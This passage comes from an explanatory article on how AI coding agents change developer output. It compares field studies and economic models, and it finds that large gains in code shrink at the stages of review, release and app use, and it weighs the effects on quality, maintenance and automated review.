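| The same, also removing every change shared by all developers in a month | 1.46 |
| Average effect of starting to use AI, compared only with people who hadn't started | 1.14–1.18 |

He and colleagues use 1.46 as their main estimate. About 12% of extra output came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest accumulated with use. They argue that the estimates in the last row are too low, because those estimates average the first weeks with the later months and treat the company-wide rise of early 2026 as a time trend rather than an effect of AI. Their argument is reasonable, but neither estimate in that row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the direction of the effect is more certain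 than its size. Higher output may also partly cause the accumulated use, since a developer who ships more will accumulate more AI-written code.

People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests, although an official target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Longer hours also explain little of the increase. Active days rose by about one a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of it.

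Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, which took place in established projects. A company whose main product is 15 years old therefore shouldn't expect to double its output just because the company in this study did.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request. That is little compared with an engineer's salary. The extra review work was a greater burden than the spending, because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

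| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares and the rise in volume imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number without any human comment quadrupled. Human review grew, but much more slowly than the code.

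### From commits to releases and users

The study by He and colleagues had no record of what the company released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the effect of AI from lines of code to released software.

They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, who was less likely to be using AI privately, and compared how the output of both changed. The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Interactive agents" work alongside the developer, while "independent agents" take an assigned task and return a pull request.

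| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Independent agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The gains shrink at nearly every step from code to release. The headline figures, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, each add up effects from different groups of developers in different years, so the study didn't follow anyone from no AI to all three tools. The release figure also leaves out independent agents, because they can't publish releases. The column for interactive agents gives a cleaner comparison, and the gap there is still wide: 109% more commits and 20% more releases.

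The percentages also weight every developer equally, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase, however little code that is. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three effects on commits add up to about 90%, half the headline figure, and developers like these probably produce most professional output.

Another possible bias is that people adopt tools just before a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools unrelated to AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, was followed by a 23% rise. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, so the timing of adoption could explain at most roughly 23%, far less than the 109% for interactive agents.

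Release counts don't measure how much each release contains. A team that publishes monthly will have twelve releases a year whether each contains three improvements or thirty, so some of the missing gain may be in larger releases. The study also covers only public repositories, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen sharply at Apple and Chrome since mid-2025 and more mildly at Google, with little change at SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, hasn't risen in any of the four. A larger share of new apps now fails to attract even a modest audience.

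This could be because the apps are poor, because people take time to discover them, or because people have only so much use for new apps, however good. Downloads also don't measure the benefit of a bug fix in an existing app, or of a tool that someone built for herself. The result is good evidence that agents haven't yet produced a wave of popular new apps, but it tells us little about improvements to existing software.

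Other field studies also find smaller effects on code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and estimated that AI had raised developers' quarterly contributions by 3.6%. A study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, found that they opened about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most, though people may also use AI most when they have the most work to do.

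The two large studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. In their study, He and colleagues emphasise accumulated use, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of better models, because a made-up model release in August 2025, included as a test, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect held steady for months and then rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Gradual learning wouldn't normally produce such a jump, but these users were also gaining experience, so the pattern doesn't rule learning out.

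### Why faster coding speeds up delivery so little

Writing code is only part of delivering software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the change, test it with the rest of the system and release it. In a hypothetical example, a change used to take 100 hours.

| | Coding | Review | Everything else | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | – |
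| Coding five times faster | 6 | 20 | 50 | 76 | 1.32 |
| Review also takes half as long again | 6 | 30 | 50 | 86 | 1.16 |
| Coding takes no time, review as before | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Coding five times faster, no human review | 6 | 0 | 50 | 56 | 1.79 |

If coding takes 30 of the 100 hours needed to deliver a software change, making coding five times as fast makes delivery only 1.32 times as fast, because the other 70 hours haven't changed. If review then takes about 10 hours longer, because the changes are bigger or nobody on the team wrote them, the overall speedup falls to 1.16 times. Even if coding took no time, delivery couldn't become more than 1.43 times as fast without improvements elsewhere.

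Delays can grow when agents submit changes faster than people can review them. If a team's reviewers can handle ten changes a week and agents raise the number submitted from eight to sixteen, the team delivers ten and the queue grows by six every week. At He and colleagues' company before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026.

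Demirer and colleagues describe the same limit with an economic model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. They estimate that σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's work on it. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, multiplying it by ten raises output by just under 26%, and no amount of code raises output by more than 26%.

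This estimate of σ comes from the shrinking gains, so it summarises the pattern but can't independently confirm the cause. The formula also assumes that people don't use the time they save on coding for review or planning. If they do, more of the gain will reach users.

Kwa uses a similar model but reaches a more optimistic estimate for Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In his simplest version, total output grows by a factor of M^β, where M is the factor by which code grew and β is the share of time that people used to spend coding. If β is one half, output grows by √8, or about 2.8 times. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the effective increase in code is only 4.4 times, and a more detailed version of his model gives a gain of around two. His final estimate is roughly 2.5, though he notes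 that others at METR disagree.

His argument assumes that people spend their time sensibly. If Anthropic's researchers choose to produce eight times as much code, he reasons, most of it must be worth having. Demirer and colleagues' data give some reason to doubt this, because developers with interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines but made only 1.2 times as many releases. Anthropic's researchers may well use their code better than the average GitHub user, and much research code is useful without being released. Still, an eightfold increase in code is compatible with a small increase in delivered software.

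### Quality and the cost of upkeep

Extra output is less useful if it needs repair later. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and the share among individual developers' pull requests didn't rise after they started using AI. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

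Merge and revert rates can't rule out a slow decline in quality. A steady merge rate doesn't show steady quality if reviewers are approving more changes without comment. A fault may also go unnoticed for months, or developers may fix it without reverting the change. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 2.1 times for new features. Without the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. Developers who submitted AI-written changes did open more bug fixes in the following week, but their new features increased by nearly the same amount, which suggests they were simply doing more work.

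Other studies have mixed results. He and colleagues cite an earlier study, with some of the same authors, in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up briefly, but the increase in code complexity lasted much longer. Other work they cite finds that programmers rewrite agents' code more often, and that the extra output leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced people. But in a controlled experiment, developers extending code written with an AI assistant had no more trouble than those extending code written without one. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because code that one person writes carefully with an assistant may be easier to maintain than a large volume of agents' changes that few people have read.

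Even good code needs maintenance, and the company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. If its engineers spent 30% of their time on maintenance in 2024, and that time grew in proportion to the number of lines, maintenance would take 49% of their time in 2026, leaving 51% for new work instead of 70%. Agents may prevent this by also reducing the time needed to maintain code. Researchers would have to track maintenance hours and failures for several years to find out, and most of this code is less than a year old.

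### Could automated review remove the limit?

If human review slows delivery, AI reviewers could speed it up. In the 100-hour example, removing human review raises the gain from 1.32 to 1.79. Demirer and colleagues' model implies the same, because output at a stage no longer depends on human effort once AI's work there needs no checking.

The company that He and colleagues studied has moved partly in this direction. It sent more and more changes through AI review, and near the end of the study it began to approve some automatically. Reversals increased, but more slowly than output. This is the best available evidence that a company can relax human review without immediate trouble. Their estimate of 1.46 therefore includes the effect of reading less of the code, and a company that requires careful human review of every change should probably expect a smaller gain.

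The case against delegation is partly that the company's data don't record outages or security faults. Developers have also ignored most of the comments from some automated reviewers, and a reviewer based on a similar model may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the code. Companies can limit that risk by starting with changes that are easy to reverse and tracking the results, as they would with a new employee.

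Better automated review wouldn't shorten the other 50 hours in the example either. If coding and review took no time, delivery would be twice as fast, and any further gain would have to come from spending less time deciding what to build, testing it with customers and releasing it. Agents can help with some of that work too, but they can't give users more time to try new apps.
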